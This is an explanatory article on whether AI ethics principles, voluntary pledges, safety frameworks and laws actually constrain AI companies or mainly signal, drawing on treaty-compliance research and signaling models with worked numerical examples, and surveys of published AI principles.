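# AI Ethics Principles and Pledges as Signals and as Constraints

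## What AI principles and pledges are, and what it means for one to bind

AI principles are general statements of values for artificial intelligence, such as fairness or transparency, that don't specify any particular action. Companies, governments and international bodies have published hundreds of them since about 2016. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise of specific conduct that no law requires, such as testing a model in a certain way before releasing it. Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, began making pledges to governments in 2023. People have disputed whether principles and pledges change what their adopters do, or mainly improve the adopters' image, for about as long as the documents have existed. The dispute is hard to settle partly because an adopter that keeps a promise might have acted the same way without making it.

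### From principles to statutes

Principles like Microsoft's are at the loose end. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) summarises them as fairness and inclusiveness, transparency and intelligibility, safety and reliability, data privacy and security, and accountability. Few people would object to any of these, and it is hard to say what would breach one. De Laat points out that transparency alone could mean explaining how a system produced a prediction, which features of the data mattered to it, or what would have had to differ for the prediction to change.

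A pledge gives outsiders more to check. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to safety commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Anyone could later check whether a company had published its framework. Judging whether the thresholds were adequate is harder, because each company sets its own and may change its approach if it gives public reasons.

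A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of the rules take an if-then form, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks and how to manage them, collects a dozen examples. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, Meta releases a moderate-risk model with suitable protections, does not release a high-risk model, and stops developing a critical-risk model. These rules are much more exact than the Seoul text, but the company writes them, decides which risk tier a model belongs in, and can rewrite the whole framework.

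Under a code of practice, a company no longer writes its own terms. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. The code is meant to help makers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign.

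Statutes are the last kind of instrument. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment first published, describes the division of labour, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get the power to check the companies' claims. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The instruments thus gain precision and legal force from principles to statutes, but this order only loosely tracks how much each one demands, since a strict framework at a company committed to following it could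 change more than a statute that requires little.

The instruments appeared in roughly the same order. Large technology companies formed the Partnership on AI in 2016 around a common set of tenets. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. De Laat counted 24 companies with substantial AI capabilities of their own that had committed to principles by early 2021. Companies began making pledges to governments at the White House in July 2023 and made more in Seoul. Seventeen Chinese companies made pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. Frontier developers also started publishing safety frameworks in 2023. Laws came later. The EU's act entered into force in 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California finished its law that September,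 before New York, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that South Korea's broader AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois had also enacted their laws by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the American state laws.

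### Compliance and constraint

A company complies with a promise when its conduct matches what it promised, whatever the reason. The promise binds, or constrains, the company only if the company would have acted differently without it. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and then does so. It has complied, but the promise did not bind it if it would have run the tests anyway, for example because its large customers ask for the results or its own engineers want to know.

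Invented numbers make the difference plainer. Say four companies each promise six weeks of testing before a release.

| Company | Weeks it tests | Weeks it would have tested with no promise | Complies? | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | Yes | None |
| B | 6 | 1 | Yes | 5 more weeks |
| C | 4 | 1 | No | 3 more weeks |
| D | 1 | 1 | No | None |

An auditor who looks only at compliance passes A and B and fails C and D. But C broke its promise and still tested for three weeks longer because of it, while A kept its promise and would have acted the same way without it.

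Scholars of international law faced this problem long before AI pledges existed. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) distinguishes compliance, or conformity with a rule, from effectiveness, the degree to which the rule produces the desired changes in behaviour. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at about the level the industry already wanted, so compliance looked nearly perfect even though the quotas restrained very little. States can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, the new states met many of their environmental treaty obligations because factories had shut.

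A high rate of compliance may even be a bad sign. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, finds equally few, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise seldom sign treaties they expect to keep breaking. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore want to know a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty.

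Deeper commitments increase the temptation to cheat. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and an agreement to cut them by 5 percent holds if each country expects cheating to bring two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but one would expect the same pattern in company promises. Companies will keep a pledge that requires little even without enforcement, so their compliance is poor evidence of how a demanding pledge would fare.

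### The missing comparison

In real cases, nobody can fill in the third column of the table. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed danger thresholds, and they applied heightened safeguards, much as their frameworks required. They complied, at least by their own account. But they might have done the same without a framework, given how bad the publicity from a disaster would be, and outsiders have no way to check.

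Comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that did not is a poor test of whether the pledge binds, because companies decide for themselves whether to sign. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, likens the problem to a drug trial in which the sick choose to take the drug and the healthy decline, so that comparing the two groups confuses the effects of the drug with those of the disease. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a government promises not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade and similar transactions. In records on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in about 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 percent. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already dropped from 70 to 31 percent in the few years before they signed,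 partly because the Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. After adjusting for unobserved differences between the two groups, von Stein concluded that the promise itself had little constraining power.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, dispute this using the same data. Simmons had earlier estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points, and by their reading von Stein's method cuts it to 13. They attribute most of the gap to other modelling choices, such as how to handle the passage of time, and when they match signatories with similar non-signatories they get an effect close to the original. They also argue that changes in behaviour before signing may be partly due to the treaty, because a government that expects to sign and fears the embarrassment of breaking its word has good reason to start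 complying early. Similarly, a company that hires a testing team in spring because it plans to sign a pledge in summer would look like one that was going to test anyway.

This disagreement should lower expectations of settling the question for AI. Three decades of records on more than a hundred countries did not settle it, and the Seoul commitments began only in 2024, with sixteen companies. AI pledges also show signs of the same self-selection. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the earliest signatories scored best because their business practices already fitted the promises.

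Secrecy makes matters worse. Outsiders mostly know only what a developer chooses to publish, so even the second column of the table is often blank. Wang and colleagues scored companies on public documents alone, and they note that silence does not prove a breach; a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards a model against theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, little public information to base them on, and no standardised external audits. Published records can also mislead. Compliance with whaling quotas appeared near-perfect partly because the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data.

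Verification, meaning a check by someone other than the promiser with enough access to find a breach, would help with this, but it would not by itself show what the promiser would have done without the promise. An inspector can establish that a company tested for six weeks and still not know how long it would have tested otherwise. That would take further evidence, such as the minutes of a meeting where managers wanted to launch but held off because of the promise.

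### Signal, constraint, or both

A promise that has some effect can be judged in three ways. It may work purely as a signal, so that people learn something from it, or think they do, while the company behaves as it would have anyway. The dishonest version of this is ethics washing, the use of ethical language or institutions to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. A pure signal can also be honest. If von Stein is right, Article VIII gave markets a fairly accurate signal of which governments had already decided to keep payments free. A list of AI companies that already test carefully would be useful to a customer or regulator in the same way, even if no company on it tested more because it had signed.

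A promise may instead constrain developers without signalling much, most clearly once it has become law. When every frontier developer in California has to publish a framework, publishing one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, though it may still change what the careless ones do.

A promise may both screen out insincere signers and constrain sincere ones. Simmons and Hopkins argue that these effects go together, and their reasoning carries over to companies. Breaking a public promise harms the promiser, if only in reputation. Anyone who plans to break it can foresee that harm and will tend not to sign, so a signature carries information. Economists call a signal costly when an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating it. The same prospective loss can later constrain a company that signed in good faith. If a rival releases a stronger model, for example,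 the company may badly want to skip a month of testing, but the harm from breaking its word may be enough to keep the tests running. Without that prospective loss, the promise is cheap talk, a message that a company can send and later contradict without penalty, and it gives a tempted company no reason to hold back.

Signing a pledge to look good does not count against the pledge, because a company that cares a lot about its image has more to lose if it is caught breaking its word. The useful evidence on whether a pledge binds comes from cases where keeping it goes against the company's interest, because an outsider can then reasonably guess what the company would have done without it.

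## When a promise carries information

An outsider can learn something from a company's promise only if companies that mean it are more likely to make it than companies that don't. Economists and political scientists worked out most of the conditions for this decades ago in studies of job applicants and governments, and their results apply fairly well to AI pledges.

### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, which may be false. Sending it doesn't in itself make the sender better or worse off. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which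 one contains the truth.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants the level of scrutiny to equal the danger, and the developer wants it 0.1 lower. If the developer could report an exact number, it would understate the danger by 0.1, the regulator would learn to add 0.1 back, and the developer would then understate it by more, so exact reports can't stay reliable. But a cruder report can be honest. The developer reports "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above, and the regulator responds with scrutiny of 0.35 or 0.85, the midpoints of those ranges. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the developer wants scrutiny of 0.6, which is equally far from both, and at any other level it does better by telling the truth. If the developer wanted scrutiny at least 0.25 below the danger,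 even this two-level report would not stay honest, and the regulator would learn nothing from it.

Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can carry more information when the sender's and receiver's interests are more alike. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. A sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver may as well ignore the message.

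Most statements of AI principles reveal little about how careful a developer is. Careful and careless developers both want the public to think they are careful, so they will publish similar statements. An unenforced statement can still be useful when nobody gains by misleading others, for example when several developers agree on a common format for warning one another about break-ins.

### Signals that separate

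An employer faces a similar problem with applicants who all describe themselves as talented. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education adds nothing to their productivity, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net only 0.5 by getting the education, so he skips it and earns 1. A more productive worker nets 1.25 with the education, so he gets it. The employer then finds that the educated hires are worth 2 and keeps the same pay rule. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would sort the workers equally well, but higher thresholds waste more effort.

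However expensive a signal is, it carries information only if it is easier to send for people who have the quality in question. If it is equally hard for everyone, everyone makes the same choice. A long safety report is therefore weak evidence of caution if a careless company could produce it just as easily. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, argue that generative AI has weakened companies' claims about their own AI capabilities in this way, because a sophisticated account is now about as easy to write whether or not the technology exists. They cite estimates that companies' talk exceeded their investment by a set margin in about 11 percent of quarterly observations of American public companies, and in 12 to 15 percent in Chinese markets. Those figures concern claims about technology, not ethical promises, but a language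 model can draft a safety framework as easily as a product announcement.

Spence also found equilibria in which a requirement persists although it sorts nobody. Suppose half the workers are more productive and half are less, and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Even the less productive workers then get the education, because it costs them 0.4 and leaves them with 1.1 instead of 1. Such requirements, in Spence's words, "convey no information", but the employer never finds out that its belief about uneducated workers was wrong, because none apply. Safety frameworks could end up the same way. If every leading developer publishes one, a developer without one looks reckless, so they all keep publishing, and nobody discovers whether a company without a framework would behave any worse.

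There may also be no suitable signal. In Spence's example, signaling fails if workers can buy only either one unit of education or three, because one unit doesn't deter less productive workers and three cost too much for anyone. A cautious AI company could face a similar problem if its only choices were to publish principles, which any rival can do, or to stop building models, which would ruin it.

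### Paying now or paying later

Job applicants in Spence's model enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so their signals have to be costly to be credible. AI developers, however, are few and prominent and make promises year after year, so they have reputations to lose.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished these two kinds of cost. A government that wants to show it is serious can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty that it will face only if it fails to follow through, typically punishment by voters who heard its leader make a public commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

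The difference matters because money already spent gives nobody a reason to keep a promise. Suppose a company builds an expensive testing lab and later wants to skip the tests to meet a launch date. Building the lab may have shown that its managers cared about testing, or that they had money to spare, but the money is gone whether or not they run the tests. A company that would lose a large contract by skipping the tests still has a reason to run them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now usually treat signalling and commitment as alternative mechanisms, a distinction that owes much to Fearon and matches the one between a promise that informs and one that constrains.

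However, one act can both cost money upfront and change later incentives. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) notes that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next, but also makes fighting more attractive by improving the odds of winning. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A testing lab similarly costs money now and makes each later test cheaper.

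The comparison also shows why it is a mistake to class all pledges as costless signals. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, lists endorsing a voluntary framework and publishing a net-zero pledge among costless signals, and refitting a factory among costly ones. That is right at the time of signing, but a firm may later lose a lot by breaking its pledge, depending on who is watching and what they can do about it.

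*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) extended Fearon's two kinds of signal to four. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI examples in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models, policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies |
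| Sunk costs | At the start | Testing facilities, licensing and registration requirements for algorithms |
| Installment costs | Over time, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools that account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning some back | More interpretable models, work on investment standards, alternative design principles |

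A licensing requirement may reveal how seriously a government takes AI risks, but compliance reveals little about a company that has no choice. A public commitment to test models constrains a company only if someone would notice and care when the tests stopped.

The brief's case study of private companies compares two decisions. OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the company's tests, when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers liked the card, but Imbrie and colleagues judge that it did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had already set competitors racing and led Google to speed up its internal reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something comparable, and the brief treats the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. NDTV reported that Dario Amodei,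 Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar account on a podcast, saying the company had an early Claude in 2022 and kept it back for fear of starting an arms race.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the brief appeared, and Axios (2023) noted reports that the brief was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive it briefly removed. The comparison is also somewhat too favorable to Anthropic. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how much a chatbot could earn, so the delay may have looked much cheaper in 2022 than it does in hindsight. The delay also couldn't work as a signal until outsiders learned of it.

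### A model of signing

A small model with invented numbers shows how these costs determine which companies sign a pledge and which keep it. A company that signs gets a benefit B of 6, in whatever units it uses to weigh goodwill, customers and lighter regulation. The promised conduct, say six weeks of safety testing before each release, has a net cost k. For a willing company k is −1, because the tests are worth slightly more to it than they cost. For a middling company k is 5, and for a reluctant one it is 10. A company that breaks the promise faces an expected loss L, which is the chance of detection times the penalty.

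A company that signs gets B − k if it keeps its word and B − L if it cheats. If they don't sign, the middling and reluctant companies don't test and get 0, while the willing company tests anyway and gets 1.

When L is 0, the pledge is cheap talk. The middling company gets 1 by keeping its word and 6 by cheating. The reluctant company would lose 4 by keeping its word and also gets 6 by cheating. Every company signs, but only the willing one tests, and it would have tested without a pledge.

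If L rises to 5.5, the middling company gets 1 from testing but only 0.5 from cheating, so the pledge changes its behavior and it tests. The reluctant company still gains 0.5 by signing and cheating, so an outsider can't take a signature as proof of good conduct. If L is 8, cheating would leave the reluctant company 2 worse off than staying out, so it doesn't sign. Outsiders can then learn something from a signature, and the pledge still constrains the middling company.

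Two conditions explain these results. A company that has signed will keep its word if L is greater than k, and a company that intends to cheat will not sign if L is greater than B. A pledge can therefore constrain some signatories at values of L well below those needed to distinguish them from cheats. Making a pledge more prestigious, for instance by launching it at a summit, attracts cheats unless the expected loss rises too.

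L is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so relying on penalties quickly becomes hopeless as detection gets worse. An L of 8 could mean a penalty of 16 with an even chance of getting caught. If outsiders catch one breach in a hundred, the same L requires a penalty of 800, over a hundred times what the company gained by signing. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are models in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever it says. Better verification moves a pledge towards that end.

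So far we have assumed that a company can only keep its promise or break it. In practice it can often rewrite the promise, as developers have done with promises to pause. Let r be the loss from rewriting, perhaps from a week of bad press. With L still at 8 and r at 1, the middling company gets 5 if it signs and later deletes the testing requirement, compared with 1 if it tests. The reluctant company, which previously did not sign, also gets 5 by signing and rewriting. The table lists every outcome.

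| Setting | Willing (k = −1) | Middling (k = 5) | Reluctant (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | Signs and tests | Signs and cheats | Signs and cheats |
| L = 5.5 | Signs and tests | Signs and tests | Signs and cheats |
| L = 8 | Signs and tests | Signs and tests | Stays out |
| L = 8, r = 1 | Signs and tests | Signs and rewrites | Signs and rewrites |

Raising the penalty doesn't help in the last case, even to an L of 1,000, because the company revises the promise instead of breaking it. Only the smaller of L and r deters a company, so a strict penalty is useless where revision is easy. There are good reasons to let companies revise their promises, since a test that made sense for one model may be pointless for the next. The problem is revisions that weaken a promise just when it starts to constrain the company. A pledge could make these harder by requiring notice or an outside body's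 consent.

### How audiences respond

The model treats B as fixed, which is doubtful. In Spence's market, the employer sees how new hires turn out and adjusts the wage. Audiences that see signatories break their word should also come to value signatures less. Suppose the three kinds of company are equally common, and B is 6 times the share of signatories that keep their word. With L at 0, every company signs but only a third keep their word by testing, so B drops to 2. All of them still sign, because signing brings a small benefit and has no downside.

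Learning helps more when L is 5.5. If every reluctant company signed and cheated, B would fall to 4, less than the 5.5 they would lose by cheating. In the only stable outcome, B is 5.5 and fewer than one in five reluctant companies sign, which is just enough cheating to remove any gain from it. This is close to Fearon's result that leaders don't bluff. A sceptical audience can deter most cheats even when the penalty alone would not.

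But Spence's employer sees how productive the workers are, while outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company ran its tests. Without that evidence, B may stay at 6 for years. People may also misread costly signals. In three controlled experiments, Quek (2016, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*) found that participants with strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but the receivers didn't back down as the senders expected. It is an open question whether customers and regulators read AI pledges more accurately.

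A single B also combines audiences that want different things. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* includes developers that want the public's trust, governments that want their citizens' trust, and competitors that want to know whether they can safely take precautions themselves. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that a signal's meaning can vary by context and change over time as people respond to perverse incentives. A pledge to test for biological weapons risks might reassure a regulator, attract a researcher who worries about those risks, and make an investor expect delays.

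These groups also differ in what they can see and do. Recruits who join the company may find out whether the tests happen, and can leave if they don't. A business customer sees the published results and can switch to another supplier. A regulator can demand documents if the law allows it. Investors are the least likely to punish a breach that makes money. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see a similar weakness in promises between states, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

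Some customers would even penalise a company for keeping its word. Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms, for example, led to a dispute over its designation as a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in that dispute in March 2026. The business lost by keeping such a promise belongs in k, and a company may have underestimated that loss when it signed.

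### When keeping the promise gets more expensive

Rivals can change k as well. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who says delay hurts frontier developers so much because they have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and margins shrink, and each week of waiting shortens that period. Suppose a rival's launch raises the middling company's k from 5 to 9 after it has signed. The company already has the benefit of signing, so it compares a k of 9 with an L of 8 and breaks its promise. It meant to keep the promise when it signed, and would have done so without the rival's launch.

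The effect can reverse if rivals are bound too. A company loses fewer customers by spending six weeks on tests if it knows its competitors are doing the same. If this lowers k to 2, an L of 3 is enough to hold the company to its promise. Joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments could help, but only to the extent that each company believes the others are complying.

Sunk costs can also lower k at the moment of temptation. Suppose 3 of the middling company's 5 goes on building a testing lab, and only companies that have built one may sign the pledge. Once the lab is built, the tests cost only 2 more, so an L of 4 is enough to make the company run them. The reluctant company stays out, because the 3 it would spend on a lab and the 4 it would expect to lose by cheating add up to 7, more than the 6 it would gain. Without the lab requirement, an L of 4 would neither make the middling company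 run the tests nor keep the reluctant company out.

Patell and Guest raise two further problems, which they call power shift and type shift. They ask whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The gains from breaking such a promise might be so large that an aggressive government would behave well for years until it had the technology, then renege. Penalties that look heavy today might also be trivial in an economy that AI had made much richer. The stakes are lower for a company, but the same thing could happen if a model's value grew faster than the penalty for releasing it untested.

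Type shift means that the sender's own aims change, either because new people take over or because the existing ones change their minds. A company's k may rise from −1 to 5 after a change of chief executive or a stock market listing. Its earlier spending on safety is then poor evidence of what it will do next, because it reflected the priorities of managers who may have left. A contract with a penalty clause would still apply to their successors.

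## How AI principles multiplied and what they say

If careful and careless organisations both gain from publishing principles, there should be many similar documents, and researchers in the late 2010s found them. Their counts are a good record of how the documents spread and what vocabulary they share. But the counts cover only what organisations wrote, so they would not show whether two banks with the same statement about fairness treat their customers differently.

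### Counting the documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents, 88 percent of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional societies, intergovernmental bodies and other groups, including a federation of trade unions. The researchers grouped the values in these documents under eleven headings. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, and solidarity the least common, appearing in six. No heading covered all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half, and the researchers concluded that a global convergence was emerging around those five.

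"Global" overstates the geographic range of the 84 documents. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union with its member states account for 53 of them, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) chose a smaller set of 21 guidelines that had proved relevant in international debate. He left out most corporate and purely national documents but kept the well-known lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM, along with official texts from the United States, the EU and China. He counted an issue as covered only if the guideline gave it at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. De Laat later tabulated the wording of the principles published by 19 AI companies, the ones on his list that had their own. The table compares the three counts on the five themes they share.

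| Theme | 84 documents (Jobin and colleagues) | 21 guidelines (Hagendorff) | 19 companies (de Laat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 95% |
| Fairness | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Safety, avoiding harm | 71% | 71% | 89% |
| Responsibility, accountability | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 68% |

The same themes rank high across reviews, but their order depends on how each review counts them. Hagendorff counted explainability separately from transparency, while Jobin and colleagues combined them. Sustainability appears in only 17 percent of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, but Hagendorff grouped it with well-being and the common good, and that category appears in 71 percent of the documents he reviewed. These rankings are therefore weak evidence of anyone's priorities.

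The studies also confirm one another less than they seem to, because their samples overlap. Nearly all of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines are among the 84 in some version, and de Laat took many of his companies from the list that Jobin and colleagues compiled. Counting each document once gives odd results too. IBM, Microsoft and Intel each appear twice among the 84, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, appears three times. In Hagendorff's set, a 75-word list from Microsoft counts as much as a 108,000-word volume from the engineers' association IEEE.

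Other researchers have studied different samples of documents and found much the same vocabulary. Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard (2020) sorted 36 prominent documents into eight themes, and Corrêa and colleagues (2023) found 17 recurring principles in 200 documents. But Schiff and colleagues (2021) compared 112 documents by sector and found that public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than companies did, engaged more with law, and consulted more people in the drafting. By 2020, the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had listed more than 160 guidelines, only a small fraction of which had any enforcement mechanism.

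Only two of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines discussed protection for whistleblowers, and only one dealt with hidden costs such as energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data. Hagendorff also reported that none discussed existential threats. That is too strong, because one of the 21, the Asilomar principles published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". His paragraph rule may explain the discrepancy. If so, it shows how much these results depend on the coder's threshold for counting a topic.

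### Where the agreement ends

Organisations that endorse transparency disagree about what to disclose. Jobin and colleagues found proposals to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, the laws that apply to it, who is responsible for it, and how much money was invested in it. Organisations also disagree about how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mainly from companies. Each group thus tended to favour the remedy it was best placed to supply. Hagendorff similarly observed that the most frequent principles are those for which engineers already have, or could develop, a technical fix.

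Fairness is an even clearer case, because two organisations can both honour it while acting in incompatible ways. Suppose two banks each use software to assess 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and the software predicts perfectly who would repay: 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second. One bank approves everyone who would repay. It treats people with the same prospects alike, but the first group gets loans at twice the rate of the second. The other bank wants both groups to have equal access to credit, so it approves 45 people from each. This means turning away 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lending to 15 in the second who won't repay.

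Both banks can truthfully say that they follow a principle of fairness. No bank can follow both policies at once while the groups' repayment rates differ, however good its software is. In the study by Jobin and colleagues, the heading "justice and fairness" includes non-discrimination, access and distribution, so a statement defending either policy would be counted under it. A critic who thinks one of the banks is acting unfairly can't point to a breach, because the principle doesn't settle which policy is right.

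Principles also conflict. Publishing the records a company used to train a model would make the model more transparent but might expose the people in the records. A list that includes both transparency and privacy doesn't help an engineer decide whether to publish unless it ranks the two. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples shows that even official lists group principles differently. The European Commission's guidelines have separate headings for privacy and fairness, while the OECD's principles place both under a broader heading about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

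It is often unclear who has to act. Of the 84 documents, 24 address the issuer's own staff, members or sector, 27 address several groups at once, and 13 don't specify an audience. De Laat adds that companies tend to write about AI with their own applications in mind, without saying so. Philips is thinking of medical devices and Facebook of its own platform, so the same sentence from each could cover quite different systems.

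### Why so many organisations wrote them

Political scientists who study how policies spread usually consider four explanations, and all of them could apply to AI principles.

| Explanation | Why an organisation publishes principles | Pattern one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | It is unsure what to do and copies organisations it respects | Prominent bodies publish first; later texts repeat their wording, even where it fits badly |
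| Pressure | Peers, customers, staff or the public expect it to | The most visible organisations publish first, often soon after a scandal |
| Competition to set the rules | It wants its own version to shape later law and standards | Publication clusters around legislative debates; content differs with the issuer's interests |
| Learning | It has seen principles work elsewhere | Later texts drop what failed and become more specific |

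Any of these processes could have produced the surge after 2016, so the surge doesn't help to choose between them. The shared vocabulary looks like imitation, and some organisations certainly copied. A 2023 California resolution, archived by LegiScan, reproduces the 23 Asilomar principles in full. But legislators might have done the same after studying the Asilomar text and judging it sound, so copying doesn't rule out learning.

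Some of the similarity arose because organisations endorsed a common text. Companies that join the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded coalition, pledge to try to uphold its tenets. De Laat therefore counted members as committed to principles, even though five of the companies, including Amazon and Apple, had no qualifying statement of their own. Counting such endorsements as separate signs of agreement overstates how many organisations reached the same view independently. Members could also leave easily, and four of the companies on de Laat's list had apparently done so by early 2021.

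Learning from results is the least likely explanation for the early wave of AI principles. In 2019 Hagendorff found almost nothing about how anyone had put ethical goals into practice, and only two of the 21 guidelines he reviewed contained any technical explanation, so an organisation drafting principles then had few results to learn from. Learning may have played a larger part later. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) has separate tables for standards and for assessment tools alongside its table of governance documents, as one would expect if people had found general principles hard to apply.

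Competition to set the rules best explains the differences between issuers, such as the split between audits and technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues saw the rush of documents as showing a strong interest in shaping AI ethics to suit each group's priorities. In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups published its own principles, which *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presented as the goals of an emerging movement amid a backlash against Silicon Valley. This case also fits the explanation, because a group that only wanted to imitate the industry would have had little reason to write a rival list.

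The evidence for pressure is mixed. The companies De Laat studied include household names such as Google and Samsung, as the theory predicts, but also Sage and SAP, which sell software to businesses and attract much less public attention. Clients may have pressured Sage and SAP, or the two may have followed the larger companies.

Separating these explanations properly would require knowing which organisations published principles, which did not, and when. Shipan and Volden (2008) had the equivalent information for anti-smoking policies in the 675 largest American cities over 25 years. They found evidence of all four mechanisms, with coercion by state governments in place of pressure, and found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Inventories of AI principles list only the organisations that published something. Without data on those that faced similar pressure and published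 nothing, nobody can work out how much the pressure contributed.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Organisations are still publishing new lists of AI principles. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published ten, and King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the launch. The King had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the text was then developed in confidential discussions.

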